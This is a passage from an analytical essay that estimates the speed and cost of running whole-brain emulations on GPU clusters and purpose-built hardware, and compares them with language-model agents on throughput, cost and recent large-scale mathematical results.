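| Launching four programs | 10 µs | 10× |
| One hop across the network | About 1 µs | About 100× |

If the chips could do all of this at once, the cluster would run at 1.4× to 4×, limited by the slowest item. If they did one thing after another, it would run at about 1× to 2×. The result also depends on how often neurons fire. At an average of three spikes per second, the memo's more conservative assumption, the synapse data alone would limit the cluster to 0.5× to 1.4×.

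The benchmark results provide an independent check. Running at 3.7× real time, the RTX 4090 delivered about 3.5 billion spikes to synapses per real second. Each H100 in the emulation would have to deliver about 5 billion per simulated second, so at the RTX 4090's rate the emulation would run at about 0.7×. The H100's memory is about three times as fast, which suggests a speed of roughly 2×. That may be a little low, because a chip that simulates more neurons spreads the overhead of each launch over more work.

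For a cluster of 20,000 H100s, 5× real time is optimistic, and the memo's inputs imply something closer to 1× to 4×. These figures assume that five compartments per neuron are enough. If a faithful model needed 100, the arithmetic would take about 230 microseconds per step, and the emulation would run at less than half real time.

### Using more chips

Spreading the brain over more chips leaves each one with less to do. On 20,000 chips, the neurons and synapses together take between 35 and 84 microseconds per step. Running at 5× leaves 20 microseconds per step, and launching programs takes 10 of them. Fitting the neurons and synapses into the other 10 would require between 70,000 and 170,000 chips. No number of chips would reach 10×, because the launches would use up the whole step. Keeping a single program running on each chip can avoid some of the launch time, so the limit might be higher,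 but network delays would remain.

Feng and colleagues measured how much faster a brain simulation runs on more hardware. Their whole-brain model ran 3.8 times faster on 18,432 nodes than on 4,608, close to the ideal of 4. A model of half a brain scaled with 93% efficiency from 2,304 nodes to 9,216. Efficiency dropped to 71% at 18,432 nodes, so the last doubling made the simulation only about 1.5 times faster. By then each node had so little left to compute that it was waiting for messages from the others.

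### Using the brain's own delays

A spike in a living brain takes time to reach its target, and a computer simulating the brain can use that time to deliver the message. *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale multi-area model simulations* (Lober, 2024) gives delays of milliseconds between areas of the cortex, but as little as 0.1 milliseconds within an area. If each area stays on one machine, the machines could exchange spikes every millisecond of simulated time instead of every 0.1 milliseconds. *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks* (Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel, 2026) takes the same approach, since communication among all the machines at once is now the bottleneck in large simulations.

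Feng and colleagues use delays in a similar way. Their program sends urgent spikes first and the rest while the processors compute. The average delay in their model is 76 steps, though the shortest is one step. This method made the whole program 59 to 262% faster than standard communication software did.

At 100×, a delay of 1 millisecond becomes 10 microseconds, enough for several hops across a network. At 1,000× it becomes 1 microsecond, or about one hop. Delays could therefore raise the network's speed limit from about 100× to somewhere near 1,000×, if neurons with very short connections share a chip or a circuit board. They would do little to speed up the cluster of H100s, because arithmetic and memory traffic limit its speed, and neither depends on how long spikes take to arrive.

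### Building special machines

Purpose-built machines have run the small benchmark much faster than graphics chips. Senk and colleagues plotted speed against each chip's feature size. Halving the feature size fits four times as many transistors into the same area, and on ordinary processors the speed has risen about as much. If that continues, ordinary processors are unlikely to reach 10× without much better algorithms. The FPGA cluster reached 20× with 28-nanometer features, so by the same rule it would reach 100× at about 12.5 nanometers, a size chipmakers passed years ago. Senk and colleagues consider 100× plausible for such machines if engineers also design a communication system to match.

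This estimate is for about 100,000 neurons, and a human brain has 860,000 times as many. At 35 FPGAs per circuit, the 2023 design would need about 30 million FPGAs for a whole brain. The benchmark's connections are random, so a program can regenerate them from a random-number generator as needed, and it can use the same strength for all synapses between two types of cell. Feng and colleagues regenerate synapses this way, and together with a compressed index it cut their memory use to 22% of the original. An emulation has to store its synapses, because they are the information that makes it a particular person, and they change as that person learns.

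A better-suited machine would keep its memory next to its arithmetic units, as some commercial chips already do. Cerebras's WSE-3, a processor the size of a whole wafer, has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory with a rated speed of 21 petabytes per second, about 7,000 times faster than an H100's. A human emulation of 2 petabytes would need about 45,000 of them. At that memory speed, the network between the wafers would limit the emulation's speed before the neurons or synapses did, probably to somewhere between 100× and 1,000×. This is a theoretical estimate, and getting a brain model to use that much hardware efficiently would be a big engineering project.

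Reaching 10,000× is much harder. BrainScaleS reaches that speed because all its neurons sit on one wafer. Since one wafer holds fewer than 100,000 neurons, a human brain would need more than 860,000 wafers. At 10,000×, a spike with a 1-millisecond delay would have 0.1 microseconds to get from one wafer to another. A signal can cover 15 meters of wire in that time, but a single hop on LineShine's network takes ten times as long.

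### Simplifying the brain

Simpler neurons would give only a limited speedup. Point neurons would remove most of the 11 microseconds of arithmetic, but the synapses would still need as much data as before. Longer time steps would also reduce the arithmetic but not the number of spikes, and they would make the emulation less accurate. When Lu and colleagues compared their 1-millisecond steps with steps a thousand times finer, the neurons' voltages were about 5% off after one simulated second, and the errors tended to grow in longer runs. Real neurons are noisy, so a person's thinking might survive errors of this size, but a one-second test can't show whether it would over years of research.

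A much larger gain would require leaving most of the synapses out of the simulation. In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities, which is hundreds of times fewer than the emulation needs. One way to approach that figure is distillation, training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. The memo's author thinks this could work for a few seconds of behavior at a time. It is much less clear whether it would reproduce how a person's beliefs and plans develop over years, since the training data would have to include years of the emulation's life.

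A distilled researcher might run far faster than 5×, but it would be a simulation rather than an emulation, so it might not respond as the person would to questions they have never faced.

### Three speeds for the rest of the argument

No measurement gives a speed for a human emulation, so the later sections use three assumed ones.

The figure for clusters of graphics chips is 5×. It is generous for 20,000 H100s, but a larger cluster or better chips might reach it.

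The estimate for purpose-built machines is 100× biological speed. It extrapolates from results for a circuit about a millionth the size of a human brain, and it assumes that someone will build a machine that keeps petabytes of memory close to its processors. It is also the lower of the two speeds Salamon assumed.

The highest figure is the 10,000× in Yudkowsky's example. No known machine design would run a whole human brain this fast. At that speed, each 0.1-millisecond step of the simulation must finish in 10 nanoseconds, in which time an electrical signal travels about 1.5 meters.

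## What it costs to speed up an emulation

The second premise is that a project could afford these speeds for a useful number of people. Hanson (2016) makes the most favorable case for it in *The Age of Em*, arguing that the cost of running an emulation is probably proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. Doubling the speed about doubles the cost per hour of clock time, so an hour of the emulated person's own experience costs about the same at any speed in that range. This is because a brain works through billions of slow parts acting at once. A computer can run faster by dividing those parts among more processors, or run more slowly and save money by giving each processor more of them.

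If Hanson is right that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, a century of thought costs the same whether it takes 100 years or four days, and a project that wants it sooner only needs more hardware at once. That cost could still be high. *The Age of Em* starts by assuming that emulations are cheap to make, which Hanson expects perhaps within a century.

Hanson also expects a typical emulation to run at about 1,000×, well below the million-fold top cheap speed. One reason is that two emulations can talk naturally only if signals pass between them within a reaction time, so at 1,000× their computers have to be within 15 kilometers of each other. The limit falls to 1.5 kilometers at 10,000× and 15 meters at 1,000,000×, and space that close to everyone else is expensive. In *Variations*, another chapter of the book, Hanson expects the first emulations to run near ordinary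 human speed, before an early shift to speeds within a factor of four of 1,000×. The alignment proposals all rely on early emulations.

### Memory and computing

An emulation needs enough memory to hold the state of every synapse, however slowly it runs, and it needs computing power in proportion to its speed. Let *M* be the hourly cost of the memory and *K* the cost of computing one hour of brain activity. Then

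cost of a clock hour = *M* + *K* × *s*

cost of a subjective hour = *M* ÷ *s* + *K*

At low speeds, memory accounts for most of the cost of a subjective hour. Running faster spreads the same memory cost over more subjective hours, so at high speeds memory adds almost nothing and a subjective hour costs about *K* whatever the speed.

*Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) compares two emulated people, Anna and Ben. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power but no more memory. Slowing down therefore saves Ben much only while computing makes up most of his bill. Memory and computing cost the same at speed *s* = *M* ÷ *K*, where *M* is the cost of memory and *K* is the cost of computing at human speed. Hanson had asked Grace for figures on the brain's memory and computing to find this speed, which he called the "base" speed in a blog post,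 *The Ghosts Of Em*. The middle estimate was a ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. Between the base speed and the top speed of a million times human speed, cost is roughly proportional to speed, and this range spans at least a factor of a trillion.

On graphics chips, the changeover comes at about 2×, as the next part shows. The two figures differ so much mainly because they assume different kinds of memory. At a ten-billionth of human speed, each 0.1-millisecond step would take more than 11 days, and the whole brain could be stored on ordinary disks. Near real time, the processors need each synapse's data within microseconds of a spike, so all the data has to be in the fast memory attached to the chips, which costs far more. So *M* isn't really a constant. A project could run an emulation very slowly and quite cheaply, but no alignment proposal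 has a use for an emulation that slow.

### The price of one emulation

The 2026 memo behind the 5× estimate is also the best source on cost. It starts from Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate that a human brain model with five compartments per neuron needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second to run in real time, 98% of them for synapses. An H100 does 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second of the kind a brain model can use, so the arithmetic alone would take about 200,000 H100s. The estimate leaves out long-term learning, and including it would roughly double the requirement to 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

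The memo then makes two reductions. Updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it cuts the synapse arithmetic about 800-fold. The neurons still need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the total falls at most 44-fold. Because chips also lose time passing spikes to each other, the memo assumes a gain of 10 to 50 times, with 25 as the central value. Using 16-bit numbers then doubles each chip's speed. The result is between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, with a central figure of 6 × 10¹⁷.

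At this point the emulation is memory-bound, so the size of the synapse data determines the number of chips. The dollar figures are based on a cloud price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Case | Memory | H100-equivalents | Clock hour | Subjective hour at 1× | Subjective hour at 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Central | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
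| Pessimistic | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $16,000 |

The central and optimistic cases depend on the untested step of deleting many of the weakest synapses.

The arithmetic for one real-time emulation would keep about 9,000 H100s busy. The memo gives about 5,000 because it counts the gain from 16-bit numbers twice, first by halving the number of operations and then by doubling the rate at which the chip does them. With the corrected figure, a cluster of 20,000 chips could run the emulation at 2.2× real time, compared with a little over 4× using the memo's figure. The correction fits the earlier recalculation, in which the neurons and synapses took 35 to 84 microseconds of each 100-microsecond step, equivalent to between 7,000 and 17,000 chips.

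For the central case, *M* is $40,000 an hour and *K* is about $18,000. Memory and arithmetic come on the same chip, so a project that rents H100s pays the larger of the two rather than their sum.

### How the cost rises with speed

The formula so far assumes that twice as many chips do the computing twice as fast. In practice, part of each time step stays the same length however many chips share the work. On the H100 cluster, launching the programs takes about 10 microseconds per step, and this alone would hold the emulation to 10×. Call that ceiling *s*max. Each step has 100 ÷ *s* microseconds of clock time, the fixed part uses up 100 ÷ *s*max of them, and the chips have to fit everything else into what remains. The computing cost of a subjective hour becomes

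*K* ÷ (1 − *s* ÷ *s*max)

Running an emulation at a tenth of its speed ceiling adds 11% to the cost. Running it at half the ceiling doubles the cost, and running it at nine tenths multiplies the cost by ten. The figures below are for one emulation on H100s, with a ceiling of 10×.

| Speed | H100s | Clock hour | Subjective hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1× | 20,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| 1× | 20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
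| 1.8× | 20,000 | $40,000 | $22,000 |
| 5× | 90,000 | $180,000 | $36,000 |
| 8× | 360,000 | $720,000 | $90,000 |
| 9× | 810,000 | $1.6 million | $180,000 |
| 10× | No number is enough | | |

Up to about 1.8× human speed, extra speed is free, because the project has to rent 20,000 chips for their memory anyway. Beyond 1.8× the chips are fully busy, and by then the fixed delay adds more than a fifth to the computing bill. On this hardware, cost is proportional to speed over almost no range, whereas Hanson takes it to be proportional over at least a factor of a trillion. A given amount of thought is cheapest at just under twice human speed and costs about 60% more at 5×.

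Hanson's blog post *Fast Em Bosses* describes a curve of the same shape. Very slow emulations cost extra because their mental states must be stored. Above those speeds, cost rises in proportion to speed up to perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that, each 1% of extra speed adds more than 1% to the cost, and the premium approaches infinity at a maximum that might be a billion times human speed. With a ceiling of a billion, the formula gives a surcharge of 0.1% at a million, so Hanson's two figures are consistent. The disagreement is almost entirely about the ceiling, which on present graphics chips is about 100 million times lower than Hanson supposed.

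Purpose-built machines would raise the maximum speed. If the network limit were 1,000×, a subjective hour would cost 11% extra at 100× and twice as much at 500×. Such a machine could run emulations cheaply at up to about 100×.

These machines might also be memory-bound all the way up, which would make speed close to free. The design sketched earlier uses about 45,000 wafer-sized processors, and its network would limit it before its memory did. If each processor rents for $100 an hour, fifty times the price of an H100, the machine would cost $4.5 million per clock hour, or $45,000 per subjective hour at 100× and $4,500 at 1,000×. The rental price is a guess, based on a wafer having room for several dozen H100-sized chips. At 100×, an hour of thought would cost about as much as it does on H100s in real time but arrive a hundred times sooner. However, a customer would have to pay for the whole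 machine, because a tenth of it couldn't run an emulation even at a slower speed.

### Whether brain signals are local enough

The formula also assumes that the chips can evenly divide everything except the fixed delay. One objection is that emulating a brain is mostly communication, because each neuron has thousands of connections reaching all over the brain. If every chip had to receive every spike, running the emulation twice as fast would double the traffic into each chip, and adding chips wouldn't reduce it. The speed of each chip's link would then limit how fast the emulation could run.

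Signals in a brain travel through the tissue between neurons at no more than 120 meters per second. Engineers could therefore divide an emulated brain into small cubes and give one to each chip, which would exchange signals only with the chips handling the six adjacent cubes. The traffic through a cube's faces depends on their area. Running the emulation *s* times faster on *s* times as many chips shrinks each cube to 1/*s* of its volume and 1/*s*^(2/3) of its surface area, while signals cross each unit of surface *s* times as often. The traffic per chip therefore grows only as the cube root of *s*. A thousand-fold speedup needs ten times as much traffic per chip, or 10,000 times as much across the whole machine. Communication still grows faster than computing, but slowly enough that cost could stay nearly proportional to speed over a wide range of speedups.

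Dividing the brain into cubes helps less with delay. If 20,000 chips share 1,400 cubic centimeters, each cube is about 4 millimeters across, and a signal in the fastest fibers crosses it in 34 microseconds. Passing a message from one chip to the next takes about 1 microsecond on a network like LineShine's, so relaying messages between neighboring chips could keep up with the fastest fibers only up to a speedup of about 30×. Above that, the machine needs either faster links between neighbors or direct lines for the long fibers, and the cubes were meant to avoid direct lines. The locality argument is good evidence against a ceiling of 3× or 10× in principle, but it can't support a ceiling in the millions for a machine that fills a building.

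Raising each processor's clock rate does not avoid this problem either, because a processor uses more energy per operation at higher clock rates, and Hanson's million-fold figure already depends on cheap energy.

### Compared with a living researcher

The memo compares the emulation with a senior knowledge worker at $200 an hour. One emulation costs $40,000 per clock hour and does one to five hours of thinking in that time. An hour of emulated thought therefore costs $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the worker's rate.

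This comparison understates the emulation's cost per hour of work, because it assumes the emulation never sleeps or takes holidays. A full-time researcher works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If the emulation does the same in each subjective year, a working hour costs about $35,000 at 5× and $175,000 at 1×.

Hanson describes two ways to reduce the waste. The first is to run sleep and leisure at very high speed. This shortens the interruption on the clock, but eight hours of sleep takes at least as much computing at high speed as at low speed. The second is to use a "spur", a copy made at the start of the workday and ended when its task is done. Because each spur is copied from a rested original, the project needs very little computing for sleep, and Hanson estimates the saving at a factor of two or three. However, nobody learns anything from the day's work, so spurs would be suitable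 for checking a proof or reviewing a program but useless for a researcher who is meant to build on the same line of thought for decades.

### What a cheaper brain model would change

Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second is about 600 times lower than the memo's central figure and 14,000 times lower than the starting point of 1.4 × 10¹⁹. Eight H100s could do that much arithmetic for $16 an hour.

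Arithmetic is no longer the main expense. Storing 170 trillion synapses takes 170 terabytes even at one byte each, which fills more than 2,000 H100s and costs about $4,300 an hour. A brain model with Carlsmith's estimate of the arithmetic and the memo's 2 petabytes of data would still need 20,000 chips and cost $40,000 an hour, but it could run faster. The arithmetic alone would allow those chips to run at 2,500×. In practice the launch delay would keep them below 10×, but a subjective hour at 9× would cost $4,400 instead of $180,000. Storing less data would lower the hourly cost of the emulation itself.

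A model that shrank both enough to fit on eight chips would be far cheaper to run. Fifty people at 10,000× would need 4 million H100s and cost about $70 billion a year if the work could be spread perfectly, which a large state could easily afford. However, eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, about 0.03% of the data in the emulation. Most of the information that makes the emulation a particular person would have to be redundant or recoverable from what was kept, and nobody knows whether it is.

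### Fifty researchers

Yudkowsky's example on Arbital has fifty uploaded researchers. The table prices them using the memo's central figures, 20,000 H100s per person at 5×, on the assumption that speed rises in proportion to the number of chips. This assumption is very optimistic above 10×, because by the earlier calculation no number of H100s would reach that speed.

| Speed | H100s for fifty people | Cost per year | Subjective researcher-years per year |
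|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 1 million | $17.5 billion | 250 |
| 100× | 20 million | $350 billion | 5,000 |
| 10,000× | 2 billion | $35 trillion | 500,000 |

Each subjective researcher-year costs $70 million in every row, so a century of thought from all fifty researchers would cost $350 billion at any of these speeds. With perfect scaling, running faster does not raise the total cost. The obstacle to high speed is that all the chips have to exist at once, and at 10,000× they would cost more per year than the United States economy produces.

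Fifty emulated researchers running at 5× are affordable, at $17.5 billion a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Its *AI data centers* puts American investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, or more than $400 billion a year, of which the fifty researchers would take about 4%. But 250 living researchers at $200 an hour would produce the same number of researcher-years for $100 million a year, 175 times less. The project would also give up whatever AI systems could do on the same chips. Allowing for the launch delay, each emulation needs 90,000 chips to reach 5×, which raises the annual cost for fifty to about $79 billion.

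The project also has to scan its researchers. The memo estimates that imaging one brain in a year would take about $4 billion of microscopes, if engineers can combine the speed of today's fastest instruments with the resolution of slower ones. Scanning fifty people within a year would take $200 billion of equipment, more than eleven years of running costs at $17.5 billion a year. Reusing one set of microscopes would keep the cost down but take fifty years. Running fifty copies of one person would need only one scan.

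### How many chips there are

The memo uses a forecast of 18 million H100-equivalents in the world's supply of AI chips at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. Two billion is twenty times the 2027 figure.

More recent estimates suggest that the forecast is about right for 2025 and low for later years. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to an Epoch AI newsletter, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The total tripled that year, so about 13 million were new. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, 2026 would add about 33 million, bringing the total to 53 million, and the total would reach roughly 137 million by the end of 2027.

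Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 of the largest sites had about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. This implies a world total of about 44 million, while the sales trend gives only about 33 million for that date. The 44 million estimate may be too high because some of the sites are still under construction.

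An H100-equivalent is also an awkward unit for this purpose. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it by how many 8-bit operations a chip can do, mostly on circuits that a brain model can't use, whereas an emulation needs memory. For current chips, counting by memory gives a similar result. Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s and has 192 gigabytes of memory, or 83 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, compared with 80 for the H100. The unit would become misleading if chipmakers increased arithmetic capacity faster than memory.

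On these figures, fifty researchers at 10,000× would need about 38 times all the AI chips sold by the end of 2026, and 15 times the likely total a year later. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total would pass the 2 billion needed around the end of 2030. Electricity would probably run short first. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, and data centers draw about twice the rated power of their chips, so 2 billion H100s would need 2.8 terawatts. That is about four fifths of the electricity the world generates, and around a hundred times what AI computing uses now. Newer chips do more computation per watt, but they would have to improve enormously to make up a hundredfold difference.

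At 100×, the lower of Salamon's two speeds, one researcher would need 400,000 H100-equivalents. Fifty would need 20 million, nearly two fifths of the world's stock at the end of 2026. With the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, a project could run 85 people at between 1× and 5×, or four people at 100× if some future machine could make the chips scale perfectly.

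## Serial speed and parallel copies in machine-learning systems

The chips that could run four emulated researchers at 100× speed can also run language models. Premise 3 of the argument is that language models cannot deliver the same work sooner. The premise is already false on speed and cost, by margins that no likely correction to the emulation figures would close. It is more likely to hold for the quality of the work.

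### Why the same chips run a language model faster

A language model produces text one token at a time, and a token averages about three quarters of an English word. For each token, the computer runs the model's layers in order. Large models have on the order of a hundred layers, so each token takes about a hundred sequential computations. An emulation takes 10,000 time steps per simulated second. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens a second, so an emulation of that person would take about 3,000 sequential time steps per token, about thirty times the number of sequential computations in the model.

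A layer also suits AI chips better than a time step of the emulation does. Computing a layer is mostly multiplying large blocks of numbers stored together in memory, which AI chips do best, and it involves one chip or a few. A time step uses synapse data scattered across memory and ends with all 20,000 chips exchanging spikes.

A language model's serial steps are not much quicker than an emulation's. A hundred-layer model running at 750 tokens per second, a speed that OpenAI now offers some customers, finishes a layer every 13 microseconds. An emulation running at 5× has to finish a time step every 20 microseconds. The model is faster mainly because it needs far fewer steps per word.

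DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, has an optional module for speculative decoding, in which a small network drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. When the drafts are right, one pass through the layers yields more than one token.

The difference in memory is much larger. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses 49 billion of them for any one token. At one byte each, the parameters take up 1.6 terabytes, the memory of 20 H100s. An emulation needs 2 petabytes in the central estimate, 1,250 times as much. For each second of speech at a human pace, the chips read about 160 gigabytes of DeepSeek's parameters, plus a cache of the earlier text. For the same second, the emulation moves 4.4 petabytes of synapse data under the assumptions used earlier, about 27,000 times as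 much as the 160 gigabytes of parameters.

Answering a question doesn't change a language model's parameters, so a cluster can store them once and run many conversations through them together, with a separate cache for each. An emulation that learns, however, changes its own synapses. Two copies of the same researcher start with identical data, but by the end of the first day they have different memories, and each needs its own 2 petabytes. Emulations with frozen synapses could share most of their data, but they would never remember what they had worked out.

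### Tokens per second

The testing company Artificial Analysis, in *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, defines output speed as the number of tokens received per second while the model is generating them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs at 78 tokens per second on ordinary hardware. The chipmaker Cerebras reports in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) that its wafer-sized processors run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That implies about 68 tokens per second for Fable 5.

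Cerebras has since described faster systems. SnipVote's *Cerebras Deploys Trillion-Parameter AI Models* (2026), which contains AI-written summaries of a company post, reports 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second for a 3-trillion-parameter model spread over 59 wafers. The cloud company Gimlet is aiming for up to 3,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, according to Lagonsin's *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (2026).

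The table converts these speeds to words, using 150 words a minute for speech and 240 for silent reading, and compares them with an emulated person's talking speed.

| | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person speaking | 3.3 | 150 | 1× |
| Person reading silently | 5.3 | 240 | 1.6× |
| Emulation at 5×, speaking | 17 | 750 | 5× |
| Claude Fable 5 (implied) | 68 | 3,100 | 20× |
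| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 3,500 | 23× |
| Emulation at 100×, speaking | 330 | 15,000 | 100× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | 750 | 34,000 | 225× |
| 3-trillion-parameter model on 59 wafers | 1,000 to 2,000 | 45,000 to 90,000 | 300× to 600× |
| Gimlet's target | 3,000 | 135,000 | 900× |
| Emulation at 10,000×, speaking | 33,000 | 1.5 million | 10,000× |

Ordinary language-model services already produce words faster than a 5× emulation could speak them, and services on fast hardware produce them faster than a 100× emulation could. Only an emulation at the 10,000× speed in Yudkowsky's example would be well ahead of any commercial service.

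The network leaves room for language models to get faster. In the 59-wafer system, data takes about 2 microseconds to move from one wafer to the next, or roughly 120 microseconds for a full pass. If these hops were the only delay, the system could generate about 8,500 tokens per second for a single conversation. Each conversation occupies only one wafer at a time, so the software fills the others with work from other conversations. Fast output is also becoming more power-efficient. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, says that using graphics chips to process the prompt, and wafers only to generate the answer, yields five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed.

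### Why tokens are a poor measure of thought

Comparing a reasoning model's output speed with human speech exaggerates the model's speed advantage, because people do much of their thinking without words. A mathematician may see in seconds that an approach will fail and need ten minutes to explain why. A reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens before a short answer. Two models can also need very different numbers of tokens for the same problem, and output speed leaves out the time an agent (a model that acts through tools) spends waiting for programs to run.

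A model with fast output can still act too slowly, as results on Realtime-Bench show. The benchmark has 50 games and web tasks, such as buying a ticket before it sells out, in which a late action can fail. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in his newsletter *Import AI* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best pass rate against a running clock, at 36%. Models set to reason at length passed 70 to 80% when the clock was paused while they worked, so they could do most of the tasks but thought for too long. Bensinger's emulated watchers, who would have to step in before an AI project did damage, might have an advantage over such models if they needed less time to think.

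### Clock time on tasks of known length

A fairer measure is the time a skilled person needs for a task divided by the agent's clock time, including tool runs and failed attempts. If an agent finishes a four-hour task in 20 minutes, the agent's equivalent speed is 12×. This number can be compared directly with the speed factor *s*, since an emulation with no outside delays finishes a task in 1/*s* of the usual time.

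Failures lower it. Let *H* be the human time, *t* the clock time of one attempt and *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds. An agent that retries until it succeeds needs *t* ÷ *p* on average, so its equivalent speed is

*p* × *H* ÷ *t*

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports agents' success rates on research tasks, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. EconoTimes summarizes the figures in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise is not a precise measure of how much the models improved.

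An emulation running at 5× would finish a three-hour task in 36 minutes. An agent that succeeds on 46% of attempts and retries until it succeeds would match that on average if each attempt took less than about 17 minutes. In that time it could generate about 70,000 tokens at ordinary speeds, or 750,000 at the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras.

The agent can also make its attempts in parallel. If failures were independent, four attempts would give a 91% chance of at least one success, and each could take the full 36 minutes. In practice, when one attempt at a task fails, the others often will too, and someone has to identify which attempt succeeded.

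The agents are far cheaper than an emulation. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. At the memo's $8,000 per subjective hour, that would buy 18 subjective minutes of thought from an emulation running at 5×.

### One emulation or thousands of model instances

One emulation needs 20,000 H100s for its memory. In the memo behind the 5× estimate, each running instance of a current frontier model uses 8 to 16 chips, and each instance of the larger models expected by 2028 to 2030 uses 100 or more.

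| Use of 20,000 H100s | Running at once | Work in one clock day |
|---|---|---|
| One emulation at up to 5× | 1 | Up to 5 subjective days |
| Current models, 8 to 16 chips each | 1,250 to 2,500 | 1,250 to 2,500 agent-days |
| Larger models, 100 chips each | 200 | 200 agent-days |

The emulation would do more total work only if an instance of a current model did less than 1/250 to 1/500 of what a living person does in the same time, or less than 1/40 for the larger models. The comparison also overstates the emulation's output, since the emulation probably could not reach 5× on that many chips and would sleep for part of each subjective day.

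The memo's instance counts are probably too low, because they assign every instance its own chips. Instances that share parameters can run on the same chips at once. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, described below, gives a rough check. It used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours and cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Renting 20,000 H100s, the size of one emulation's cluster, for 88 hours at $2 an hour costs $3.5 million. If OpenAI's bill was near that figure, a cluster of that size can run about 10,000 agents, four to eight times the memo's number.

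Total work matters less if a problem is one long chain of steps, but even there the emulation is no faster than the machine-learning system, at least at producing words. Better hardware would not reverse this. The purpose-built machine sketched earlier needed about 45,000 Cerebras wafers to run one person at 100× or more. At 59 wafers per model, the same machine could hold 760 copies of a 3-trillion-parameter model. Each copy would produce words three to six times as fast as a person running at 100×, and many agents could share it.

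Salamon argued that emulations would keep pace with AI because both would gain from better chips. The two may improve at the same rate, but a chip would initially do thousands of times less work running emulations than running AI.

### What large groups of agents have done

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The question is whether, under the equations of fluid flow, the speed of a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

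OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on September 1 the researchers set groups of agents, all running an unreleased model, to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about the same equations without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, so they moved agents over from the others and gave them the new result. They also occasionally used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the rest.

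A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The effort on this problem used 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

On average, the system produced about 410,000 tokens per second, or 41 per agent, only 12 times the speed of human speech. Each agent wrote around 13 million tokens, equivalent to about 1,080 hours of talking, or half a working year. Together, the agents wrote the equivalent of more than 5,000 working years of talking. An emulated mathematician running at 5× human speed would have had 18 subjective days in the same 88 hours, at about the same cost.

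The agents shared results sparingly, sending one message for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. They sent 2.7 million messages in all, about three an hour per agent. The overhead of coordinating many copies is one of the main arguments for preferring a single fast mind, but it was evidently manageable here. Nobody knows how long the proof would have taken a person, since mathematicians had worked on the question for about 90 years without settling it.

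A second example comes from Physical Superintelligence, a startup that used an unreleased Anthropic model. According to Clark, the startup's system took until the third day of a run to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a question about the limits of quantum computers that had been open since 2008. Lean accepted that proof too.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to this approach because agents can try many ideas at once without waiting for experiments, and a computer can reject wrong proofs. A project can therefore tolerate thousands of failures for one success. People still chose the problems and redirected the agents in the Navier–Stokes case, but they did not supply the proof.

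### Choosing and judging research

Most research has no equivalent of the Lean proof checker. Somebody has to decide which question is worth asking, whether an experiment answered it, and when to give up. Running a thousand instances can make up for a low success rate only if something can pick out the good attempt, and without a proof checker, a person often has to do that.
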